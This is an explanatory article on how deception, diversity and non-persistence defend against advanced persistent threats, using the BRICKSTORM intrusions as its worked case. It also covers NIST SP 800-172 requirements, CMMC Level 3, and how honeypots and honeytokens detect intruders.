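# Cyber deception, diversity and non-persistence as defenses against advanced persistent threats

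## How advanced intruders work and what these defenses aim to change

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is an adversary, usually a state or a group working for one, with the skill and resources to pursue one target repeatedly over a long time. Much of computer security tries to keep such adversaries out. Cyber deception, diversity and non-persistence are three families of defense for when that fails, and each takes away something an intruder depends on after getting in.

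Deception means planting false targets. Defenders place a honeypot, a system with no legitimate use, where an intruder will touch it and reveal the intrusion. A honeytoken is a false piece of data, such as a credential or a document, whose use raises an alarm. Diversity means using different implementations so that one flaw does not affect all of them. Without it, an organization risks common-mode failure, in which several components fail together from one cause. Non-persistence means letting components, data or access exist only for a limited time. Administrators may refresh a server by rebuilding it from a trusted copy, whether or not they suspect a compromise, or issue ephemeral credentials, which are keys, certificates or tokens that expire soon after issue. The US standards agency NIST includes all three defenses in its enhanced requirements for protecting sensitive government information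 from APTs.

AI laboratories have a particular reason to be interested in these defenses because much of their value is in model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals or disrupting the laboratory's systems.

### Assumed breach

These defenses share a premise that security practitioners call "assumed breach", which means planning as though a capable intruder will get in or already has. This shifts the defender's focus from finding and closing holes to asking how far someone with one working login could get and how soon anyone would notice. The aim is cyber resiliency, a system's ability to keep serving its purpose while under attack or already compromised. A related aim is to raise the attacker's work factor, the effort needed to succeed, at every step after the first.

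The case for the premise rests largely on flaws that nobody could have patched in time. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on a year of investigations by Google's incident-response business, 32 percent of intrusions in 2025 began with the exploit of a software flaw, more than with any other method. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same findings, Kutscher (2026) reports an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attackers were on average using a flaw a week before its maker released a fix. Flaws exploited before a fix is released, known as zero-days, expose even organizations that install every patch on the day it appears.

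State groups also break in by methods that take much less effort. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory which agencies of several other countries co-signed, lists flaws whose catalog numbers date from 2014 to 2023. It also describes password spraying, in which attackers try a few common passwords against many accounts. Its recommended remedies include patches, multifactor login and switching off unused services. These are part of basic security hygiene, which also includes an inventory of machines, least privilege (each account gets only the rights its work needs), logging, and segmentation (dividing a network so that access to one part does not open the rest). Organizations that assume they will be breached therefore still need basic hygiene, though Mandiant calls prevention "ideal" and preparation "mandatory."

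### The BRICKSTORM intrusions, step by step

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, September 2025) describes a series of break-ins at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. BRICKSTORM is the intruders' main backdoor, a program that lets its operators back into a machine at will. Google attributes the campaign to UNC5221, its label for a group with suspected links to China, and to closely related groups. The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average.

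A second account, *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), follows a single victim and reports that the intruders had access from April 2024 to at least September 3, 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Canadian counterpart and the National Security Agency. Together, the two accounts cover nearly every stage of an intrusion.

The intruders usually entered through internet-facing firewalls and remote-access devices at the edge of the network, although Yoder and colleagues often could not establish the route because the victims' logs no longer went back far enough. In at least one case the intruders used a zero-day. An attacker with such an exploit relies on thousands of organizations running the same device, so that one discovery can be used many times. Diversity limits that reuse, but it is weak protection at the point of entry, because the intruder needs only one vulnerable device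 and a company with three makes of gateway gives them three to try. Diversity helps later, if the exploit that opened the first machine fails on the second.

Once inside a network, the intruder wants a foothold, meaning access it can return to. The BRICKSTORM operators put theirs on appliances (self-contained devices such as firewalls and storage units) and on VMware vCenter, the server from which administrators control an organization's virtual machines. These systems generally cannot run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches ordinary computers for suspicious behavior. The operators edited startup scripts so that the backdoor would relaunch after a reboot. They typically worked through one infected machine and kept two or more others as backups. CISA also found that the malware monitors itself, and reinstalls and restarts itself if interrupted.

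Intruders put all this effort into keeping their access, and non-persistence aims to make that harder. If systems were rebuilt weekly, an intruder who stayed 393 days would face 56 rebuilds and would have to survive each one or break in again afterward. Some implants do survive rebuilds. More simply, a refresh schedule that covered servers and laptops but not appliances would have left these footholds in place.

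Diversity has a mixed record at this stage. One related group got onto Dell backup systems by using a default administrator password that Dell had written into the product, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked hackers exploited Dell zero-day since 2024 (CVE-2026-22769)* (2026). Because the password was part of the product, different customers' systems shared the same weakness. But BRICKSTORM is mostly written in Go, a programming language that compiles for many platforms, and Yoder and colleagues found it on Linux and BSD appliances from several manufacturers, so buying from different suppliers did not by itself keep the backdoor from running.

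The operators next needed credentials. On one vCenter server they installed a filter, entirely in memory, that could read usernames and passwords as administrators logged in. In at least two cases they used vCenter to clone the virtual machines of key systems such as domain controllers, the servers that check logins for a whole Windows network and hold its account database. They never switched the clones on, so they could copy the database from the disk image without the security software inside running. In one log that Google published, 28 minutes passed between the order to clone and the deletion of the clone.

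Stolen credentials are useful only if they are genuine and still valid. Deception mixes false administrator accounts with the real ones, and an alarm goes off when somebody tries to use a false one. Copying the database doesn't trigger the alarm, so the warning comes only after the theft. Expiry makes old stolen passwords worthless, but it is less effective against the login filter, which collects a fresh password each time an administrator signs in.

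Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. On April 11, 2024, the intruders in CISA's case were controlling a web server in the victim's outer network through a web shell, a planted script that runs commands sent to it over the web. The same day, they used a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person) to reach a domain controller in that outer network and copy its database. On April 12, they used a second service account to reach a domain controller in the internal network. There they found the credentials of the outside company that managed the victim's IT, and used them to reach vCenter. They also reached the server that confirms users' identities to other services and took cryptographic keys from it. The investigators could not determine when the web shell arrived or how the intruders got the second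 account's credentials, so the preparation may have taken much longer than the two days on record.

An intruder moving this way relies on an accurate picture of the network and on accounts with permanent powerful rights. Honeypots and systems that change their addresses make that picture inaccurate. Under zero standing privileges, no account holds powerful rights permanently, and administrators receive them for a task and then lose them. In this case, the rights would have had to expire quickly, because the intruders crossed from the outer network to the inner one within about a day. Rights that expired weekly would probably still have been valid when the intruders needed them.

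The operators then searched for their target. Yoder and colleagues report a recurring interest in the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and individuals whose work touched on Chinese economic and espionage interests. The operators used applications with permission to read any mailbox in the organization. In other cases they browsed to specific folders or logged in to internal code stores. An intruder searching this way has to trust labels, so a defender can plant a false document in a plausible folder. The document takes little effort to create, and no legitimate user has a reason to open it. The equivalent in an AI laboratory would be decoy weights, which are false model files that the laboratory plants for a thief to access or steal. Non-persistence of data also helps, because an intruder cannot steal an archive that its owner has already deleted.

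Exfiltration is copying data out of the victim's systems. BRICKSTORM can relay traffic, so its operators could use the victim's internal websites from their own workstations, as an employee would, and download whole code repositories as ZIP files. Several layers of encryption hid the connection, and some of the servers at the other end ran on ordinary commercial cloud services. At this stage the intruder relies on the data being real and on the owner not discovering the theft. NIST uses "tainting" to mean planting data that reveals its own theft. Canary weights are similar, but they are real weights with a hidden mark that lets the owner recognize a stolen copy. Neither technique recovers what was stolen. Diversity helps little once an intruder is downloading files with a valid login.

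Eviction is often temporary. At one victim, the operators installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the incident response had begun, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The Hacker News (2026) relays a worse case from the security firm Volexity, involving a group that overlaps with UNC5221. Volexity discovered the intruders in September 2025, during an incident response engagement, after they had been inside for at least 18 months. After the cleanup, they used stolen administrator credentials to get back into the firewall, gave themselves remote access and infected a storage device. Investigators then found that the group had also compromised the firewall of the company that managed the victim's IT, which they believe was the original way in. Rebuilding every machine the victim owned would have left that firewall compromised, but revoking the stolen credentials would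 have closed the route the intruders used to return.

Refreshing a server from an unpatched copy can also restore the weakness that let the intruder in, so non-persistence is of little value without patching. The Hacker News' *Azerbaijani Energy Firm Hit by Repeated Microsoft Exchange Exploitation* (2026) describes three waves of attack through the same mail server between December 2025 and February 2026, despite several attempts at cleanup.

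These groups can also change their tools easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Suspected Chinese APT Rebuilds EggStreme Malware After Exposure* reports that another group compiled an altered component 12 days after the security company Bitdefender exposed its malware, while its methods stayed much the same. Detection that depends on recognizing particular malware therefore soon becomes outdated. A honeypot can detect an intruder who interacts with it without needing a description of the malware.

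### What dwell time measures

Dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, is the usual measure of how well defenders notice intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the worldwide median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the median for espionage was 122 days. The BRICKSTORM figure of 393 days is not directly comparable with these medians because it is an average for one campaign, and a few very long intrusions can pull an average far above the median.

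The overall median dwell time combines very different kinds of intrusion. Ransomware gangs want their victims to know about the attack, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A short dwell time may therefore reflect how soon the attackers chose to reveal themselves more than the defender's skill. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to more long-term espionage and more cases of North Korean IT workers infiltrating companies, so the figure could have risen even if no defender became slower.

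The sample is also limited to intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated, so an intruder who entered in January 2025 and remains hidden does not count toward the 2025 median. The Hacker News' *Daxin Resurfaces in Taiwan Alongside Stupig Pre-Login SYSTEM Backdoor* (2026) describes a possible extreme case, which Symantec's researchers found in 2026 on a machine at a multinational manufacturer's Taiwanese subsidiary. They suspect that the intrusion went unnoticed for 13 years. The evidence is thin because it rests heavily on creation dates inside the malware, which an author can falsify, and the machine sent no monitoring data before May 2026. Even for known intrusions, the starting date may be missing. Many organizations keep logs for 90 days, and those logs cannot show how somebody got in a year ago.

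Dwell time is also a flawed way to compare the three families because it covers only intrusions that someone discovers. A working honeypot shortens it by helping defenders discover intruders early. A scheduled rebuild that removes an unnoticed intruder leads to no discovery, and neither does an exploit that fails because the next machine runs different software. Non-persistence and diversity could therefore both work well without changing the published medians.

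## What the NIST documents require

NIST covers deception, diversity and non-persistence in two documents. Special Publication (SP) 800-160 Volume 2 is a handbook for engineers on how these defenses might affect an attacker. SP 800-172 states several of the same ideas as requirements that a federal agency can include in a contract.

### Goals, techniques and effects

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a NIST handbook (Ross, Pillitteri et al., December 2021), describes cyber resiliency as an emerging specialty within systems engineering. Its four goals are for a system to be able to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. Each goal is supported by more specific objectives. Techniques are broad classes of method for reaching those objectives, and implementation approaches are particular ways of applying a technique. Engineers can select and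 adapt whichever parts suit their system.

Deception, diversity and non-persistence are all techniques in this sense. So are two related defenses, unpredictability (varying what defenders do and when they do it) and dynamic positioning (moving or distributing systems and data so that attackers cannot rely on their location). Misdirection and tainting are two approaches within deception. Evidence that one approach works may not carry over to the rest of the technique; for example, a trial of false passwords reveals little about how well false documents work.

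The handbook also names five effects that a defense can have on an attacker. "Redirect" means discouraging attackers or steering them away from the real target. "Preclude" means preventing a step of the attack or making it useless. "Impede" means making a step slower or harder, and "limit" means reducing the damage or how long it lasts. "Expose" means discovering attackers or learning about their methods. The handbook divides these effects further. Under "impede", for example, "exert" means making the attacker spend more effort, which is the same idea as a higher work factor. Under "preclude", "expunge" means removing something harmful, such as malware that an intruder has already installed.

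In these terms, a scheduled rebuild that removes an unnoticed intruder precludes further use of the foothold and limits the damage, although measurements of dwell time would not reflect this.

### The five requirements of 2021

*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) sets out 35 requirements for contractors and other organizations outside the federal government. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to protect. The 35 requirements apply only to CUI associated with a critical program or a high-value asset. They add to the 110 basic requirements in SP 800-171, which NIST did not design to counter APTs.

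Most requirements are a single sentence, often with blanks where the agency fills in details such as which systems are covered and how often the contractor must act. A discussion follows, with explanations, examples and cautions. Ross and colleagues describe the discussions as informational only, so the advice in them does not bind the contractor.

Five of the requirements cover the defenses described above, and Ross and colleagues list these effects for them:

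| Requirement | Redirect | Preclude | Impede | Limit | Expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13.1e Diversity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.13.2e Unpredictability | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3.13.3e Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3.13.5e Relocation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3.14.4e Refresh | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Requirement 3.13.1e is to create diversity in components that the agency names, so that malicious code cannot spread as far. Organizations often standardize on one set of products because it is cheaper and easier to manage, but this risks common-mode failure. Ross and colleagues also expect diversity to help against supply chain attacks, in which somebody tampers with a product before the customer receives it.

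Contractors can comply without running several operating systems. They can use antivirus products from different makers, which issue updates at different times, or buy servers from one supplier and employees' computers from another. Address space layout randomization also counts. It places the parts of a program at varying memory addresses, so an attacker cannot treat every copy of the software as identical.

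Using several makes of gateway at the edge of the network gives an intruder several chances to get in. Another of the examples addresses this weakness of diversity. An organization can run one supplier's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the network, inside another supplier's. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of holding a working exploit for each product. If the two products are alternative entrances, the chance of getting in is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one runs inside the other and the attacker has to break both, the chance is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). Both figures hold only if the flaws in the two products are unrelated, and the benefit shrinks if both suppliers built on the same faulty code.

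Ross and colleagues warn that smaller organizations may find diversity "challenging and perhaps not practical". They also advise organizations to consider the vulnerabilities that the extra components may introduce.

Attackers plan around what they have observed, and 3.13.2e is meant to make those observations less reliable. The organization has to change its systems in ways and at intervals that the agency specifies. It might randomly shorten how long credentials stay valid, do routine work at different times of day, switch suppliers or rotate people's roles. Ross and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty may cause attackers to miscalculate, hesitate or become easier to see. They mention no drawbacks, but such changes can also make work harder for defenders, who rely on regular patterns to notice problems.

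Ross and colleagues do acknowledge that problem for 3.13.5e, which requires organizations to distribute and relocate particular functions or resources at a set frequency. Practitioners call this moving target defense. It can mean moving a task to another machine or changing the network's addresses, names or layout. An intruder who has to search for the target again spends more effort and may make a visible mistake. But defenders also have to protect a constantly changing system, so Ross and colleagues tell organizations to update their tools and train their staff. How well relocation works depends largely on which systems the intruder already controls. The BRICKSTORM operators had access to vCenter, which administrators use to move virtual machines, so they could probably have looked up each machine's new location.

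An organization can also meet 3.13.5e through fragmentation, which means splitting data across several components so that a thief who reaches one does not get all of it. Fragmentation is much less useful against a thief with a valid login to the application that reassembles the data.

Requirement 3.13.3e is worded very broadly. The organization must use whatever means the agency specifies "to confuse and mislead adversaries", and the discussion suggests misdirection, tainting and disinformation. Misdirection sends malicious code to an artificial environment where defenders can study it safely. Tainting reveals the theft of data and may show where the data went. Disinformation means letting intruders find false information, for instance about the organization's defenses. This can be as small as a false credential, or an organization can mix false CUI with real CUI on a larger scale, hoping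 that a thief will lose confidence in everything stolen and take less.

False documents can also mislead the organization's own people, such as an engineer who builds a part from a false drawing. Ross and colleagues therefore want organizations to coordinate disinformation with the agency that requires it and to plan how to limit authorized users' exposure to false CUI.

Under 3.14.4e, the organization must refresh particular systems from a known, trusted state at a frequency the agency sets. Defenders often cannot tell which systems an attack has affected, so they assume a breach has occurred. The organization can reinstall machines periodically, or run services that start on demand and end with the session. Refresh is the only one of the five requirements for which Ross and colleagues list "expunge" as an effect.

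The NIST documents describe a full reinstallation as covering firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), the operating system, applications, settings and data. It also includes patches, so that it doesn't restore the weakness that let the intruder in. The refresh should happen often enough to stop an attack from spreading or having its intended effect, but not so often that the system becomes unstable. NIST doesn't specify a frequency, so an agency could fill in the blank with "daily" or "yearly", which would be very different defenses. Even a weekly refresh would probably have been too slow to stop the intruders in CISA's case.

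Refresh also depends on the trusted copy. Requirement 3.4.1e calls for an authoritative repository of approved software and configurations, with controls that log attempts to change it. An intruder who altered the repository could cause defenders to reinstall malware at every refresh. For stored data, 3.14.5e requires organizations to review storage periodically and remove CUI that is no longer needed.

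### What agencies choose to require

The 35 requirements apply to an organization only when a federal agency puts them in a contract, grant or other agreement. Ross and colleagues do not expect agencies to choose all of them, and they give no guidance on which threats would justify which requirements. They allow an organization that cannot meet a requirement itself to hire an outside provider or use an equally effective alternative.

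The Defense Department has made one such selection for its contractors. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) requires contractors at Level 3, the top tier, to meet the 110 basic requirements and 24 of the 35 enhanced ones. Government assessors check these contractors every three years.

The 24 Level 3 requirements listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Model* include none of the five in the table. A contractor can therefore reach Level 3, the top tier, without honeypots, scheduled rebuilds or a deliberate second supplier. Level 3 also omits six other requirements, including two-person approval of critical operations, ongoing monitoring for suspicious behavior, and the periodic removal of unneeded CUI.

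The regulation lists the selected requirements without explaining why the department chose them. It may have dropped requirements that are hard to define or assess, since much of what it kept is concrete. For example, Level 3 contractors must run a security operations center around the clock, have a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, and conduct penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) at least once a year. But this would not explain why Level 3 omits two-person approval, which is easy to check, or why it includes "advanced automation and analytics capabilities," which are much harder to define. The omissions are therefore weak evidence of what the department thinks about deception, diversity or non-persistence.

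They do make the selection unbalanced by NIST's own standard. Ross and colleagues recommend balancing three strategies: architecture that resists penetration, operations that limit damage, and design for resiliency and survivability. Diversity, unpredictability, deception, relocation and ongoing monitoring belong only to the resiliency strategy, and Level 3 includes none of them. It does include isolating systems from one another and keeping the trusted repository, which serve both resiliency and resistance to penetration.

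Level 3 also requires contractors to use automated tools to find misconfigured or unauthorized components and then remove or quarantine them, which partly substitutes for refresh. This works only when the tools detect the problem. The login filter in the BRICKSTORM intrusions ran entirely in memory, so a tool that compares installed software with an approved list might have missed it, but a rebuild would have cleared it.

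### Revision 3

In May 2026, NIST replaced the 2021 edition of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* with Revision 3 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). NIST explained in its May 13 release notice that it skipped Revisions 1 and 2 so that the number would match the current edition of SP 800-171.

The new edition is much longer. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that NIST added 80 requirements, withdrew 12 and significantly changed another 12. The previous edition had 35, so that would leave 103. ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center* gives a total of 115, which is 35 plus 80 without subtracting the withdrawals. Much of the new material concerns purchasing and supply chains, so the growth does not mean that NIST has shifted its emphasis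 toward deception or non-persistence.

*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), a draft that NIST released for comment in September 2025, also splits up the broad requirements of 2021 and gives each requirement a title. Heterogeneity and Supplier Diversity correspond in subject to the old diversity requirement, and Randomness to unpredictability. Deception has three titles: Concealment and Misdirection, Decoys, and Tainting. Non-persistence also has three: Refresh From Trusted Sources, Non-Persistent System Components and Services, and Non-Persistent Information.

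The split should make the requirements easier to use. Under the 2021 wording, an agency that wanted a contractor to plant traceable documents had to write that into the blank in 3.13.3e, and vague wording there would produce a vague requirement. With separate entries, an agency can require tainting without also requiring a decoy network. Ross and Pillitteri's reasons for making the requirements more specific include removing ambiguity and clarifying the scope of assessments.

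Defense contractors do not have to follow the new edition yet. As of June 8, 2026, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) still tied Level 3 to the February 2021 edition, according to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of the rule. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* reports that the department intends to update CMMC through further rulemaking. Other agencies can put the new requirements into their contracts now.

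Federal agencies do not seem to face these requirements by default on their own systems either. NIST derives the requirements from SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets default selections of those controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents and is not an authoritative source on NIST's baselines, states that the requirements in Revision 3 go beyond even the high-impact selection. If the company is right, someone has to specifically decide to add these defenses, even to systems where a breach would do severe harm.

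### Where the claimed effects come from

The effects in the table are expectations. SP 800-172 calls them "desired" and "potential" and takes them from the engineering handbook's vocabulary. Three of the handbook's five authors came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. One of its appendices matches defensive approaches and controls with attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. Ross and colleagues describe this as a "representative analysis" of how the defenses could mitigate them, so it rests on reasoning about attacks and does not measure how often the defenses succeed.

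This kind of reasoning can be sound and still omit what a buyer most needs to know. In the BRICKSTORM intrusions, for example, a domain controller's account database was stolen. If some of the administrator accounts in such a database are false, an analyst can reasonably record that deception may detect the thief. But the entry would be the same whether the defense catches one intruder in ten or nine in ten. It also wouldn't show how many real accounts the thief would use before trying a false one, or whether anyone would respond to the alarm.

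Ross and colleagues list the effects "delay" and "exert" for all five requirements, so an agency that can afford only one cannot tell from the list which would slow an attacker the most or demand the most effort from them.

Ross and Pillitteri cite "empirical data from cyber-attacks" as part of the basis for the new requirements in Revision 3. Such data can show which methods attackers use most, and therefore which defenses are worth considering. Showing that a defense works requires comparing organizations or trials that use it with ones that don't.

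The eCFR defines an assessment as a check on whether controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome "with respect to meeting the security requirements". A contractor could therefore pass a compliance assessment by placing decoys exactly where the agency asked for them, even if a skilled intruder would recognize them at once. Experiments in which people attack networks with and without decoys test more directly whether the decoys fool intruders.

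## How honeypots and honeytokens detect an intruder

Honeypots and honeytokens are decoys with no legitimate use, so anyone who uses one is either an intruder or someone who has made a mistake. They differ in how much defenders have to build, what an intruder must do to set off the alarm, and how much harm a badly run decoy can cause.

### Honeypots

Specialists usually classify honeypots by how much an intruder can do with them. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates a few network services, such as a file server or a remote login prompt. It records each connection, and some versions let a visitor guess a password, "log in" and type commands. The replies don't come from a real operating system, so *Honeypot Implementation in a Cloud Environment* (2023) describes this kind as safe to run alongside an organization's working systems.

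A high-interaction honeypot is a complete machine with a real operating system, which an intruder can take over while defenders record every step. Medium-interaction honeypots imitate a service more fully than low-interaction ones, for example by sending a worm (self-spreading malware) the reply that a Microsoft web server would send. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016) calls the division into three levels "quite academic and impractical" and reports that practitioners commonly count every imitation as low-interaction and anything with a real operating system as high-interaction. The most elaborate design is the "pure" honeypot, which *An Analysis of Honeypots and their Impact as a Cyber Deception Tactic* (2023) describes as a full-scale replica of a production environment, filled with false data.

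The simplest honeypot is often enough to detect an intruder, because the first connection to it raises the alarm. Using a real machine as a honeypot is worth the extra work mainly when defenders want to study what the intruder does next. Ferguson-Walter, a government researcher who has run several experiments on decoys, argues in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022) that keeping such a honeypot safe, realistic and up to date costs too much for many networks. She suggests using cheap fake machines and honeytokens as an early warning system instead.

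The meaning of an alarm depends on where the honeypot is. Automated scanners constantly probe the public internet, so a honeypot there mostly collects information about attacks in general. Inside a network, ordinary users and programs have no reason to connect to a honeypot, so defenders set it to send an alert on any connection. They place it among the real servers and give it a similar name and address. The alert includes the connection's source address, which often identifies a machine the intruder already controls. This works even when that machine cannot run security software, as with the appliances that held the BRICKSTORM backdoor.

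Isolation matters most for high-interaction honeypots. *Design, Implementation, and Operation of a Mobile Honeypot* (2013) warns that defenders must watch them closely, or an intruder may use one to attack other systems on the network. Defenders usually allow incoming connections but block or limit outgoing ones. However, an intruder who finds that a server cannot reach anything else may guess that it is a honeypot.

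*Enabling an Anatomic View to Investigate Honeypot Systems* (2017) describes honeynets, which are networks of high-interaction honeypots, and hybrid systems, which combine decoys of different interaction levels. In a hybrid, many lightweight imitations can cover a large range of addresses and pass only interesting visitors to a few real machines.

### Honeytokens

Honeytokens are cheaper than honeypots because defenders can plant a false key or document on a machine they already run. This difference in cost shows in the plans of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which wants to deploy two million honeytokens, compared with 20,000 low-interaction decoys inside organizations' networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

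A false cloud key is one of the most popular kinds of honeytoken. Programs use real keys to log in to rented computing services, so those keys are valuable to an intruder. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains how the company's false keys work on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Amazon accepts each key as valid, but the key belongs to a Thinkst account and has no permissions, so nobody can do anything with it. The defender saves the key in a text file where real keys would normally be. When somebody tries it, Amazon logs the request. Thinkst reads the log and sends the defender the caller's internet address and the name of the request. If the defender left that key on only one server, the defender also learns which server the intruder has reached.

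Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken* gives a delay of 2 to 30 minutes before the warning arrives, while the record passes through Amazon's logging system. That could be too late to interrupt a quick step, such as when the BRICKSTORM operators cloned a virtual machine in 28 minutes.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the software company places false keys at two levels on the code-hosting service GitHub. It stores some at the level of the whole organization, where they can reveal a breach of any code repository, and others in individual repositories to show which one the intruder entered.

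Defenders can also plant bait in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds the accounts and permissions of a Windows network. One kind of bait is a dormant account that belongs to nobody. Administrators can tag the account as a honeytoken in Microsoft's monitoring product, which then raises an alert on any attempt to authenticate with it.

A dormant account gives a warning only when the intruder tries to log in. For an earlier warning, six agencies from five countries recommend canary objects, which are false entries in the directory, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024). Administrators deny everyone permission to read the false entry and log attempts to access it, according to The Stack. An intruder who collects information on every account will try to read the false entry too.

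SecurityWeek lists three attacks that canary objects help to detect. In Kerberoasting and AS-REP roasting, the intruder asks the directory for data encrypted with keys made from other accounts' passwords, then tries to crack those passwords offline. In DCSync, the intruder poses as a domain controller and requests a copy of the account data. These attacks use legitimate functions, so defenders normally have to compare several logs to notice them. The agencies, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Five Eyes Agencies Put Focus on Active Directory Threats* (2024), say that a canary object avoids this work and "detects the compromise itself." But a canary object is triggered only when the intruder queries a running directory, so it would not detect someone reading the database from a cloned disk, as the BRICKSTORM operators could.

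A honeytoken document contains a link to a unique internet address, which the word processor or PDF reader contacts when somebody opens the file. The owner of that address then sees where the request came from. The document can therefore trigger an alert from the thief's own computer, long after the theft. It will not do so if the thief opens it offline or in a program that blocks outside links.

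A false customer record in a database cannot send an alert when somebody reads it, so defenders have to watch for its use. They can log every query that returns the record, though backups and routine reports that read the whole table will also set off that alarm. They can also give the false customer an email address that appears nowhere else, so that any message sent to it suggests somebody has copied the table. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, describes a related bait, a false export of a whole database that raises an alarm when somebody loads it. He also suggests putting a unique hostname in a configuration file as the supposed address of a database. Looking up the hostname triggers the alarm, even if the intruder's software never connects.

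### Why decoys produce few false alarms

Most detection software examines ordinary activity for signs of an attack, and attacks are a tiny fraction of what it examines. Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day and 10 of them are hostile. A detector that catches 90 percent of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent ones may seem accurate. It would raise 9 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

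9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09 percent, or about 1 in 1,100.

Even if the software caught all 10 hostile events, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 0.1 percent. To make half the alarms real, the defenders would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in a million.

Axelsson made this argument with a smaller network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be 20 true alarms and 10 false ones, so two-thirds of the alarms would be real. With 70 percent detection, that share would fall to 58 percent. Axelsson thought even this might not be good enough, because studies of people who run power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half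 the time. He knew of no similar experiments in computer security.

Decoys avoid most of this problem because the 10 million ordinary events never touch them. The number of false alarms depends on how often somebody makes a mistake, not on the amount of network traffic. If an organization's staff accidentally triggered a token once a month and its tokens caught one intruder a year, it would get 13 alarms a year, 12 of them false. Each alarm would have about an 8 percent chance of being real, which is far better than 1 in 1,100 but still low. However, a security team can investigate 13 alarms a year properly, which it cannot do with 10,000 a day.

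This advantage disappears if defenders put a token where strangers will find it. A blogger at nelson.cloud published false Amazon keys on a public website and received the first alert after about two minutes, then around ten within an hour or so. Those alerts came from people or programs scanning the internet for keys and would hide an alert from an intruder who had targeted the site's owner. Grafana Labs likewise advises against using many tokens in public code repositories.

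### The chance that an intruder touches a decoy

Few false alarms do not help if the intruder never touches a decoy. Suppose 10 of the 200 hosts (machines) on a network are decoys, and an intruder who cannot tell them apart connects to 20 hosts at random. The chance of missing every decoy is the number of ways to choose 20 hosts from the 190 real ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 20 from all 200. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore:

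1 − C(190,20) ÷ C(200,20) ≈ 66 percent.

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. An intruder who connects to only 3 hosts, chosen at random, meets a decoy about 14 percent of the time. But one who has read the administrators' documentation and knows which three servers to visit will not meet any decoys.

The chance of contact falls further if the intruder recognizes some of the decoys. If the intruder identifies and avoids half of them, 5 remain among 195 possible targets. The chance then drops from 66 to about 42 percent for an intruder who tries 20 hosts, and from 14 to about 7.5 percent for one who tries 3. Adding decoys raises the chance again. With 20 unrecognized decoys among the 200 hosts, an intruder who tries 3 meets one about 27 percent of the time.

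Intruders do not choose targets at random, and defenders can take advantage of this. Decoys that look old and vulnerable may attract more than their share of attacks. In one of Ferguson-Walter's trials, they made up 19 percent of the machines but drew 83 percent of the attempted exploits. A quiet intruder with valid credentials is harder to detect. The operators in CISA's case moved between only a few important servers. Decoys elsewhere on the network would probably not have caught them, but honeytokens on those servers might have, because the operators were already using credentials they found along the way.

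### How intruders recognize decoys

Intruders can recognize a low-interaction honeypot because it imitates only part of a system. *U-PoT* (2018), a paper on honeypots for household devices, states that an intelligent attacker can easily identify one. An intruder can send an unusual but valid command and check whether the reply is correct. If many organizations use the same honeypot software with its default settings, its standard replies become a fingerprint that anyone can look up.

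A decoy that runs a real operating system avoids that problem, but it can still look unused. A working server has recent logins, changing files, scheduled jobs and connections to other machines, and a decoy has none of these unless somebody creates them. vCenter also shows administrators how busy each virtual machine is, so an intruder who controls vCenter, as the BRICKSTORM operators did, might notice the idle ones without connecting to them.

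Defenders can respond by simulating activity, changing default settings and copying the names and software of nearby machines. Each step makes the decoy more convincing but takes more work. For honeytokens, Zeltser advises surrounding the token with realistic content and believable neighboring files so that it does not stand out.

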